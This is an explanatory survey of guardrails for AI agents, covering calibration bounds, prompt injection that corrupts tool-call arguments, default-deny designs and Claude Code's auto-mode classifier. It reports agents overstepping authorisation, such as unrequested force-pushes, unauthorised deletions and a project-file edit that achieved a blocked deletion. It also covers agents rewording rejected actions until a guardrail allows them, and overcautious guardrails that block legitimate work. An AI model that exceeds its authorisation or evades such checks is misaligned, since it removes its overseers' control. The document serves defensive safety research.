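After 299 clean cases, the Hoeffding bound is 7.1%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 15,000 clean cases. On general-knowledge questions with a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound gave no acceptable threshold for six of the seven models in any of 100 random splits of the data. The exact bound gave one in every split for four of the seven.

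A weak model that passes may have been lucky. Vicuna-13B passed the exact test for a 5% error target on commonsense questions in 14 of 100 splits, and in those splits its average error rate on new questions was 5.5%, above the target.

Kotte ran a larger survey of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error target. The best of three bounds certified 80 of them (11%), and all 80 met their targets on test data in the main run. Most of the uncertified combinations involved hard tasks where the models' overall error rate was well above the target, so any bound would have required heavy abstention.

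### Rare kinds of action

An overall guarantee gives little protection against errors on a rare kind of action. If the overall error rate is limited to α and one kind of action makes up a share *p* of all cases, the error rate for that kind could be as high as α/*p*.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied this problem in the arguments of tool calls. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient or a bank account. The researchers sorted arguments into roles such as target (where the action is directed), credential, command and content. They counted an argument as corrupted if untrusted text had changed it against the user's wishes. Targets made up about 12% of arguments, so a 1% limit on all arguments would permit corruption in about 8% of targets. In one benchmark, a guardrail with a 10% overall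 limit had a corruption rate of only 2.9% across all arguments, but it let through every target that an attacker had tampered with.

Rahman and colleagues gave each role its own threshold, chosen by conformal risk control. The uncertainty score was the argument's similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. They replayed recorded runs of six models under attack:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
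|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% |
| One overall threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% |
| A threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% |

The separate thresholds stopped every attack but also most of the useful work. Restoring suspicious arguments to trusted values, instead of rejecting the call, raised task completion to 25.2%.

Each separate threshold also needs its own calibration data. With n calibration examples, conformal risk control cannot certify a limit below 1/(n + 1), even if the guardrail lets through no corrupted arguments in calibration. Each model had at most 22 credentials for calibration, which gives a limit of 4.3% at best. All six models together had about 91, enough to certify a limit of about 3%. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified 1% for the whole pool. But if credentials made up 2% of such a pool, half of them could be corrupted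 without exceeding the limit.

Priye and colleagues studied which groups to merge so that a guardrail can certify as much traffic as possible. On requests to a digital assistant, forbidding merges between subject areas reduced the certified share by 17 to 25 percentage points, so much of the benefit of merging came from combining requests that had little in common. In a separate test on a language model's tool calls, their method certified all the traffic for a 70% accuracy target, but almost none for a 90% target.

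The exact calculation also requires the cases in a group to be independent. Calling `reconcile` 299 times on the same accounts in one afternoon provides much less evidence than 299 calls at different companies.

### Why novelty breaks the guarantee

Like good average calibration, a low average error rate is possible even if the guardrail misjudges every novel action, as long as such actions are rare. New tools also break exchangeability, because calls to them could not have appeared in the calibration set. Rahman and colleagues give a bound for this situation. If the calibration distribution is *P* and the new one is *Q*, the expected loss is at most

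α + TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If 5% of future actions are calls to new tools and nothing else changes, the distance is 5% and a 1% limit becomes 6%. For the new calls alone, the distance is 100%, so the bound provides no information.

Abstention may not help either, because the uncertainty score can fail on the same cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images and found that abstaining on the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on clean images. As the researchers degraded the images, the benefit disappeared, and abstention reduced accuracy for the most overconfident models. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded its 10% target in 14 of 16 tests.

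Some thresholds do carry over to new tools. Rahman and colleagues calibrated their role thresholds on three sets of tools and tested them on a fourth with different tools and argument names. The thresholds met a 2% limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, whereas a single overall threshold met it in 12. This is encouraging for `ledger-sync`, since the account it acts on would have the familiar role of a target. But the guarantee covers only whether untrusted text has changed an argument. It doesn't cover a case where the user asks for `reconcile` and the command overwrites the accounts, because every argument is still what the user wanted.

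Attacks were harder to stop when the attackers' values no longer appeared word for word in the untrusted text. A simpler fixed threshold then let through corrupted targets at a rate of 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the role thresholds on these new attacks reduced this to 0.04%, but the guardrail then interfered with 84% of harmless arguments.

### What each repair needs to know

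According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), no guarantee can hold under arbitrary changes in the data without assumptions about those changes or an option for the model to abstain. The available methods for restoring a guarantee rely on different assumptions.

Weighting corrects for a known change in the mix of actions. The developer weights each calibration case by q(x)/p(x), its probability in the new mix divided by its probability in the old one. If shell commands rise from 10% to 30% of an agent's actions, each shell command in the calibration set counts three times and every other action counts 0.78 times. The developer has to know both shares, and weighting can't account for a tool that never appeared in the calibration set, because there are no cases to reweight.

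Priye and colleagues tested weighting on a classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant. The target was 90% accuracy on the requests it answered. When the share of requests outside its known categories rose to 30%, accuracy fell to 75.3%. Exact weights raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests.

Weighting fails when actions look the same but their results change. If an update makes `reconcile` overwrite accounts that it used to compare, the calls are identical, so every weight is one. When Priye and colleagues simulated such a change in 5% of cases, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the accuracy they required but roughly halved coverage. When the change affected 10% of cases, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring was also slow to detect such changes. When 2.5% of cases were affected, it raised an alarm within 2,000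 checks only 11.3% of the time.

Guarantees by group still hold if some groups become more or less common, as long as the actions within each group stay similar. The developer must define the groups beforehand, know which one a new action belongs to, and have enough labelled cases in each. A new tool in a group of its own has no labelled cases, so the smallest limit that conformal risk control can certify is 1/(0 + 1), or 100%. Putting `ledger-sync` in an existing group of reporting tools would give a much lower limit, but this assumes that it behaves like them.

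Online updating adjusts the threshold as results come in. A simple rule is

new τ = τ + γ × (α − L)

where *L* is 1 if the guardrail has just allowed a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α at 1% and γ at 0.1, each harmful action that gets through lowers the threshold by 0.099, and every other action raises it by 0.001. As long as the threshold stays between zero and one without being forced, the share of harmful allowed actions over 10,000 steps must be within 0.1 percentage points of 1%.

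This rule works without advance knowledge of the change, but it requires prompt feedback on whether each allowed action did harm. It also tightens the threshold only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first call to `reconcile` overwrites the accounts.

Kotte reports that when the data changed gradually, online updating reduced the number of settings with violations from 15 of 25 to one. In abrupt transfers, it failed in 14 of 16 cases, the same number as a fixed threshold. These results are hard to interpret because the rule printed in the paper raises the required reliability after good outcomes and lowers it after bad ones, the reverse of what such a rule should do.

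Kotte's theoretical objection doesn't depend on that rule. If the data can change arbitrarily, a guardrail that sometimes allows actions, and learns outcomes only for those it allows, cannot guarantee that its error rate is within the limit at every moment. While it blocks a kind of action, it can't learn whether that kind has become dangerous, so the next one it allows may do harm.

A monitor that also received outcomes for the cases it had declined stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. On easier data, it still answered 65% to 97% of cases. To give a guardrail the same information about `reconcile`, someone would have to find out what each blocked call would have done, for example by running it on a copy of the accounts.

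## Blocking, allowing or asking when the guardrail is unsure

A guardrail that has measured its uncertainty still needs a rule for actions it can't judge. A default-deny guardrail blocks any action it hasn't judged safe, while a default-allow guardrail permits any action it hasn't judged harmful. Both treat most scratch-file deletions the same way, but default-deny blocks the agent's first call to the unfamiliar `ledger-sync` and default-allow permits it.

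### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for default-deny is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, requires a system to state when it permits access and to refuse everything else. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

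Their argument is mainly about designers' mistakes. In a system that works by explicit permission, a mistake tends to shut out somebody who should have access and who soon complains, whereas in one that works by explicit exclusion, it tends to let in somebody who shouldn't have access, and nobody may notice. Designers of a large system will also overlook some objects, which are safer if they are inaccessible by default.

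A guard model complicates default-deny because it returns a score even for actions its developers overlooked. A guardrail that trusts every score and blocks only actions with a harm probability above 5% will still allow the call to `ledger-sync`, which scored 2%. A useful default-deny guardrail must also require some evidence that the model can judge that kind of action before allowing it.

### Weighing the risk against the stakes

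How low a harm probability should be depends on what the action could gain or destroy. Suppose an action brings a benefit *b* if it is harmless and a loss *L* if it is harmful, while blocking it brings nothing either way. With a harm probability of *p*, allowing the action is worth

(1 − p) × b − p × L

on average. This is above zero when

p < b / (b + L)

The table sets the benefit at 1.

| Loss if harmful | Example | Allow below | Verdict at 2% |
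|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Deleting a file that has a backup | 16.7% | Allow |
| 19 | Deleting a file that takes a day to recreate | 5% | Allow |
| 1,000 | Overwriting accounts that have no backup | 0.1% | Block |

A guardrail that applies a 5% limit to everything therefore treats every mistake as 19 times as bad as a useful action is good. This limit is too strict for files with backups and far too lax for the accounts.

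The rule also supports choosing the default by reversibility. When an action is easy to undo, the guardrail's estimate can be badly wrong without doing much damage. If it rates a deletion at 2% and the real risk is 15%, allowing the deletion is still right when the loss would be 5. When the loss would be 1,000, the guardrail needs evidence that the risk is below 0.1%. Getting that evidence would take about 3,000 clean cases, and a new tool has none. Default-allow therefore suits unfamiliar actions that are easy to reverse, and default-deny suits irreversible ones.

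The guardrail may be unable to determine whether an unfamiliar action is reversible, but it can sometimes make the action reversible. For example, saving a copy of the accounts before `reconcile` runs might reduce the loss from 1,000 to 5. That would raise the limit from 0.1% to 16.7% without any new information about the command.

### What an answer is worth

For a single action, the rule uses only the average harm probability. A 5% estimate therefore leads to the same decision whether it comes from long experience or from averaging two theories that disagree. With a benefit of 1 if the action is harmless and a loss of 10 if it is harmful, allowing it has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 in both cases.

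This changes when the guardrail can ask someone. Suppose the 5% averages over an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 21%, as with the five-member ensemble that gave four low estimates and one high one. The limit for a loss of 10 is 9.1%, so the guardrail would block the action if the risk were known to be 21%.

| True risk | Chance | Value of allowing | Best decision | Value of best decision |
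|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.89 | Allow | 0.89 |
| 21% | 20% | −1.31 | Block | 0 |

If the guardrail learns which risk is the true one before deciding, its average result is 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.712. That is 0.262 higher than the 0.45 it gets without the answer, so asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks, measured on the same scale, come to less than 0.262. If the risk is known to be exactly 5%, asking can't improve the average result.

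Asking is useful only if the answer could change the verdict. With a loss of 3 instead of 10, the limit is 25%, so the guardrail would allow the action at either 1% or 21%. Asking would be pointless, even though the ensemble disagrees as much as before. A guardrail that asks whenever disagreement passes a fixed level will therefore ask some useless questions.

For `reconcile`, the two theories were a 96% chance of no risk and a 4% chance of a 50% risk. At a loss of 10, the guardrail would allow the call if it couldn't ask, and an answer is worth 0.18 because it could prevent harm. At a loss of 1,000, the guardrail would block the call if it couldn't ask, and an answer is worth 0.96 because it would probably let a useful call through. An answer that also settles later calls to `reconcile` is worth more. These figures assume that people answer correctly, which they don't always do.

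Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted this calculation, which they trace to 1960s decision theorists, for language-model agents. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates possible answers to several multiple-choice or yes-no questions, and asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method matched or beat the best alternatives, including rules that asked whenever confidence fell below a hand-tuned threshold.

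The method is promising for unclear requests, but it relies on the agent's probabilities. If a guardrail assigns no probability to `reconcile` overwriting accounts, it will misjudge the risk and also calculate that asking is worth nothing.

The burden a question places on the user is also hard to measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts a burden for each question an agent asks, and adds more if the question is demanding or poorly justified. To set the addition for poor justification, a language model rates the question's value out of 10. The addition is one minus a tenth of that rating, so a question rated 2 adds 0.8. The agent's score is its task reward minus λ times the total burden, where λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of burden. A developer could use the same approach for a guardrail, but would have to choose λ, and a user in a hurry would choose a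 different value from an auditor.

### Other grounds for caution

When asking isn't possible, some people would block an action with a poorly known 5% risk but allow one with a well-known 5% risk. This is called ambiguity aversion. Many people would also rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. A guardrail that acts on the worst plausible theory builds in this preference. In the example above, it would use a risk of 21% and block the action, giving up an average gain of 0.45. Giving up that gain is reasonable for a company that could not survive the loss, but hard to justify for everyday actions.

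A better reason for caution is that the average itself may be wrong. If unfamiliar actions rated 5% actually do harm 15% of the time, allowing one is worth −0.65 instead of 0.45. The problem gets worse when an agent keeps rewording a rejected action until the guardrail allows it, because the allowed version is likely to be one whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The remedy is to raise the risk estimates for unfamiliar actions, by an amount based on past errors if possible.

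Errors can also be correlated across many actions. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same guardrail and each has an agent that is about to call `reconcile`. If their risks were independent, a 2% risk would mean harm at about 20 companies. But if the same program runs everywhere, there is a 96% chance that no company is harmed and a 4% chance that about 500 are. The average is still 20. If 500 simultaneous failures would be more than 25 times as bad as 20, the limit should be stricter than the one the single-action rule gives. Trying the command at one company first could prevent harm at the others.

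### Between yes and no

Guardrails have several options besides allowing and blocking. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. The main options would work as follows for `reconcile`.

| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The call waits while the guardrail gathers evidence | Waiting alone provides no evidence |
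| Ask | A person approves or rejects the call | The person may not know what the command does |
| Dry run | The tool lists the changes it would make | Many tools have no such mode, or leave out some effects |
| Sandbox | The command runs on a copy of the accounts | The copy may differ from the real accounts, and the command may reach outside it |
| Narrower permission | The command runs with read-only access | The task may require writing |

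Holding, asking, dry runs and sandboxes provide evidence about the risk, while narrower permission limits the loss. With read-only access, `reconcile` can't overwrite the accounts even if the dangerous theory is true. Narrower permission is usually the best first choice for an unfamiliar tool when the task allows it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the tool.

Several systems combine these responses. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one that scans the code an agent has written and, if it finds calls to sensitive tools, pauses until somebody approves them. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) sorts actions into four levels of risk. At one of the higher levels, the agent must justify the action, reduce its scope where possible and ask for confirmation if the action affects sensitive data, lasting state or outside accounts. But the guard is a set of instructions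 that the agent itself loads, so an agent that has misunderstood `reconcile` would probably misjudge its risk too.

Another common response is to send the action back to the agent with an explanation. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent either gives up or proposes a revised action, which the guardrail checks again. This can let a useful task finish, but it also gives a harmful action more chances to get through. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would do so about 40% of the time. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits the number of retries, then permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. *OSGuard* also has a limit, but ends the task as a failure when it is reached.

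In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard model to choose directly between executing, asking and refusing. They collected 9,203 examples, partly from agents using real software for tasks such as team chat, ticketing and health records. The "ask" label covered acceptable actions whose purpose or target was unclear. Without this training, open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters executed more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. The trained model was more accurate than every general-purpose model in the comparison, the best of which were 70% to 73% accurate.

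A single setting controls how often the model asks. Unless "refuse" is the most probable verdict, the guardrail computes

q = P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)]

and executes the action if *q* is at least τ. With probabilities of 60% for executing, 30% for asking and 10% for refusing, *q* is 67%, so the action runs if τ is 0.5 and goes to a person if τ is 0.8. This lets a hospital and a casual user share one model. However, *q* is another confidence score, so it can be high for an unfamiliar action that the model wrongly takes for a routine one.

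### DreamGuard's hold verdict

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a guardrail that can pass, hold or block a proposed action. It is meant to catch dangers that build up over several steps, such as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the agent's work and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From this prediction it computes two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up.

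The guardrail blocks the action if the immediate score passes one threshold. Otherwise, it combines the immediate score with recent build-up scores and holds the action if the result passes a second threshold. The developers set both thresholds on safe runs, using a conformal method meant to limit the share of safe runs that trigger an alarm.

Lin and colleagues say that "hold" is for weak evidence or accumulated risk, but the rule has no separate measure of uncertainty. An unfamiliar action gets the same verdict as one with a well-established moderate risk if their scores are equal. If the network gave `ledger-sync` a low score, the call would pass.

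Thresholds can also fail on new material. The false-alarm rate was 3.7% on the benchmark used for training and calibration, but 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three others with the same thresholds. In a live test with 100 cases, DreamGuard kept a GPT-5.1 agent safe in 35 of 48 dangerous cases, compared with nine without a guardrail. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without it. The live results are good, but the main safety measures count both holds and blocks as interventions, so they don't show whether the middle verdict helped.

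### Blocking what the guardrail can't model

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) takes default-deny much further. Its guardrail checks each call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It allows a call only if some rule permits it, the call meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and every check runs without an error. It therefore blocks calls with missing or malformed data. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program follows the formal meaning of its rules, though a proof can't show that people wrote the right rules.

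LeanGuard's evaluation on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, used written descriptions of what each of 199 tools can do. LeanGuard blocks any call whose effects it can't determine. During attacks in six subject areas, these made up 13% of the calls it blocked. Across all the guarded runs, almost half of the calls with unclear effects were general shell commands. Others were orders to buy shares without a stated price, or calls to tools that nobody had described. The first call to `ledger-sync` would fall in this last group, however harmless its name sounded.

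The guardrail stopped most attacks but also most useful work. The success rate of attacks in the user's own instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks that they had completed without the guardrail. In 992 of these, LeanGuard had refused to register a medical patient. In 810, it first stopped the agent from changing something, because the researchers had given the agents permission only to read. Only 67 failures began with a call whose effects were unclear, so blocking such calls was not the main cause. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while successful attacks of the same kind fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Blocking calls with unclear effects would probably hurt a coding agent more, since it depends on the shell.

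Default-deny reduced task completion much less when permissions were tailored to the work. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the researchers wrote 583 lines of rules for 43 tools. Agents without the guardrail completed 72.7% of tasks but made at least 33 changes that the rules forbade. With the guardrail, they made none. They completed 68.9% of tasks when it only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also identified the rule a call had broken.

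LeanGuard can also look for a narrower action that the rules allow. If an account has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent wants to spend 70, LeanGuard can suggest 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. In a test on recorded runs, it found an allowed change for 88 of the 252 calls it had refused because of their arguments. When a call needs a person's approval, the approval covers only one call with those exact arguments in the current state of the system, so approving `reconcile` for a test ledger would not authorise it for the real one.

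### Deferring to a mentor

In principle, an agent can learn when to ask. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that either acts cautiously or lets a mentor choose the action. The agent ranks theories of the world by posterior probability and takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among those theories. Given the 96% and 4% theories about `reconcile`, the agent would consider only the harmless theory if β were 95%, but would consider both if β were 99%.

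To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor's behaviour at random from its posteriors. It calculates the reward *X* that the mentor would earn if both were true, and compares this with the worst-case reward *Y* of its own best plan. It defers if

X > Y + Z

where *Z* is a positive random number, or if *Y* is zero. If *X* is 0.7, *Y* is 0.3 and *Z* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 20%.

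If the true theories of the world and the mentor are among those considered, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The probability that it respects this precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

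1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where *w* is the prior of the true theory. The number *c* compares that prior with the prior of a second theory, under which the world is the same until the event happens and all rewards are zero from then on.

No evidence can distinguish the two theories until the event happens, so the odds between them stay fixed. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps considering the second theory, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or defers if every plan is worth zero. This result is attractive for novel actions because nobody has to describe the event beforehand, or even realise that it would be bad.

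The agent must be extremely cautious. If *w* is 10% and *c* is 1%, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.995%. The theorem also applies to harmless events, such as the first use of any new tool, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave many of these to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter say the general version is too demanding to compute, and they give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or stop asking.

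Their mentor also differs from an approver, because the mentor chooses an action rather than judging the one the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions, yet never take those actions. For example, an accountant who would always compare the two ledgers by hand might still approve a call to `reconcile`. Asking "How would you do this?" could therefore be safer than asking "May I run this?", though it takes more of the accountant's time.

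### The case against each default

The main objection to default-deny is that people won't tolerate it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. Chen and colleagues warn that constant interruptions teach users to dismiss even the most serious alerts. Users may also switch the guardrail off. Suppose a strict guardrail misses 5% of harmful actions, but 30% of users disable it. If all users face similar risks, the overall miss rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100%, or 33.5%. A milder guardrail that misses 20% but that nobody disables would prevent more harm.

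Default-deny can also keep a guardrail overcautious, as in the exploding bandit, because blocked calls provide no evidence.

Default-allow depends on someone having foreseen the danger and covered it in a list of forbidden actions or in the guard model's training data. A developer can forbid the command that deletes files, but an agent could get the same result by emptying the file, moving it to a temporary folder that is cleared automatically, or calling a tool that didn't exist when the developer wrote the list. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes in such a list are also harder to notice than mistakes in a list of allowed actions. A user whose harmless action is blocked will complain the same day, but a company may not discover until its next audit that an agent has overwritten its accounts.

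A guardrail can use different defaults for different actions, since the objections to default-deny are strongest for common actions that are easy to undo, and the objections to default-allow are strongest for rare, irreversible ones. When it can't tell how much damage an action could do, it makes sense to first limit the possible loss with a backup or read-only access, then look for evidence with a dry run or a sandbox, and then ask a person. If nobody answers, it should usually block the action.

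### When blocking does harm

Blocking is safe only if stopping leaves things in an acceptable state. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records to a new database. It turns off orders, copies the records, connects the shop to the new database and turns orders back on. If the guardrail allows the first two steps but blocks the third because the command is unfamiliar, the shop can't take orders until somebody fixes the problem.

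The cost rule assumed that blocking costs nothing. If blocking causes a loss *c*, smaller than *L*, the guardrail should allow the action when

p < (b + c) / (b + L)

With a benefit of 1, a loss of 10 from harm and a loss of 4 from blocking, the limit rises from 9.1% to 45%. If the third step has a 20% chance of doing harm, allowing it is worth −1.2 on average and blocking it is worth −4, so blocking is worse. The log-odds rule that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed can account for the loss from blocking because it includes the risk of abstaining.

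But simply raising the limit partway through would let an agent get a risky step approved by first starting something that is harmful to abandon. Reconnecting the shop to the old database and turning orders back on might be safer than either continuing or stopping, provided the guardrail recognises and allows those commands.

If the connection drops during a call, LeanGuard doesn't automatically repeat the operation, because it may already have taken effect. Not retrying is right for a payment, which the agent might otherwise make twice, but it could leave a migration stuck halfway.

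It is therefore better to check the whole plan before the first step, including how the agent would undo each change. Many databases can also group changes into a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do, though a transaction wouldn't turn the shop's orders back on. Timing matters just as much when the guardrail asks a person. If nobody answers until morning, asking before the first step leaves the shop open overnight, while asking before the third leaves it closed.

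## How approval works in a deployed coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran most commands or changed any file. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026 and made the default on several plans in August, hands most of those decisions to a guardrail. Anthropic has published the guardrail's main rules, its error rates and a comparison with human reviewers, so readers can see how a working system handles actions it may misjudge.

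### From proposed action to verdict

In the design that Anthropic published in March, tools that only read, such as file search, run without a check by the guard model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip this check, because version control lets a developer review them later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

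The classifier is a general language model with written instructions and more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or changes to shared resources. In the first stage, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it processes the same input again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict is final.

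The classifier trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories already configured for that folder. Anthropic instructs it to treat every other destination as external until the user or an administrator lists that destination in ordinary prose. The classifier might block the first call to `ledger-sync` just because nobody has listed the accounting service. Listing a service lets the agent send data there but doesn't permit destructive operations. Once the accounting service is listed, the classifier would stop `reconcile` only if it worked out that the command can overwrite accounts.

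A few newer rules deal with missing information. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* (documentation as of November 2026), the classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command gives the target as a variable whose value the classifier can't find. The agent can clear the block by repeating the command with the path written out. Claude Code also checks for unsaved code changes before a command that might discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. These are easy ways to supply particular kinds of missing information, but a developer had to foresee each one.

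### What the second stage gains and loses

In March, Anthropic reported error rates after the first stage alone and after both stages.

| Test cases | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

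An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 52 examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

The second stage examines only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but can't block any more. By these percentages, it released about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the dangerous overeager ones. This is more worthwhile when dangerous actions are rarer. If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would remove about 780 false blocks for each additional dangerous action it let through. That is worthwhile for a file with a backup, but probably not for accounts without one, where the loss estimated in the last section was 1,000 times the benefit.

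The classifier's 17% miss rate for overeager actions is quite uncertain. If it comes from nine misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those could be harder for a classifier to spot too.

The false-block rate of 0.4% is estimated from far more data, but false blocks still add up over a long session. If a session contains 200 checks of harmless actions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. With the first stage alone, the same session would have 17 false blocks on average.

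### Recognising danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of the remote copy, although the user hadn't mentioned doing this. In other cases the classifier treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

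In terms of the formula in the first section, the classifier predicted the action's result correctly but was wrong about whether that result was harmful, which depended on what the user wanted. A novelty detector would probably not help, since both the request and the command are common. The user could say whether the result was harmful by answering one specific question.

Anthropic's current rules require an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't say which branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, including those on sending private data outside, stay in place whatever the user says in the conversation. The classifier can still misread what a user means when it applies these rules to ordinary conversation.

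*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode in April with 128 requests to clean up jobs, files and branches or restart services. To make consent hard to judge, the test placed the targets the user had authorised beside similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 81% of those 142.

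The classifier received 91 of the unauthorised changes and missed 70.3% of them. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised changes it checked. The other 51 unauthorised changes never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it edited the project file that listed the data, which had the same effect in the test.

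Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be ambiguous. They also used simulated systems and a single agent model, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's rules. The unchecked file edits are the more lasting problem, because improving the classifier won't fix it. Exempting a kind of action from checks makes sense only if the developers know what it can do, and editing a project file can sometimes change a running system.

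### What follows a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the reason to the agent and instructs it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent therefore usually has to retry only once after a false block, which makes a cautious classifier more tolerable. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user.

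Three consecutive blocks are a strong sign that something is wrong. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, each independently of the others, it would block three in a row about once in 16 million tries. Either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks information about the systems involved, which is the usual cause according to Anthropic's documentation. Twenty blocks in a session are weaker evidence, because 5,000 checks of harmless actions would produce that many on average.

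The count doesn't protect against a harmful action that the classifier misses early. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, at least one of three reworded versions of a harmful action would get through 43% of the time. But a classifier that recognises the first version will often recognise the next, so the true rate may be lower.

A person may also never become involved. In March, an unattended run stopped when it reached either limit. By November, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to refuse the action but let the agent keep working. A few false blocks therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent can also keep looking for a way around the blocks.

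### How carefully people review

Anthropic built auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing many of them. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to the March article and 97% according to the August one. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Anthropic found that users rejected far more of the plans Claude presented, 39%, but people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

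Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the same decision automated. The classifier makes a similar mistake when it treats approval of one action as permission for another.

The prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effects clear. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Even an attentive accountant couldn't tell from a prompt to run `ledger-sync reconcile` what the command would do.

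*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This is weaker evidence of fatigue, because the code may have improved. The median time between submission and review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though that might only reflect a longer queue.

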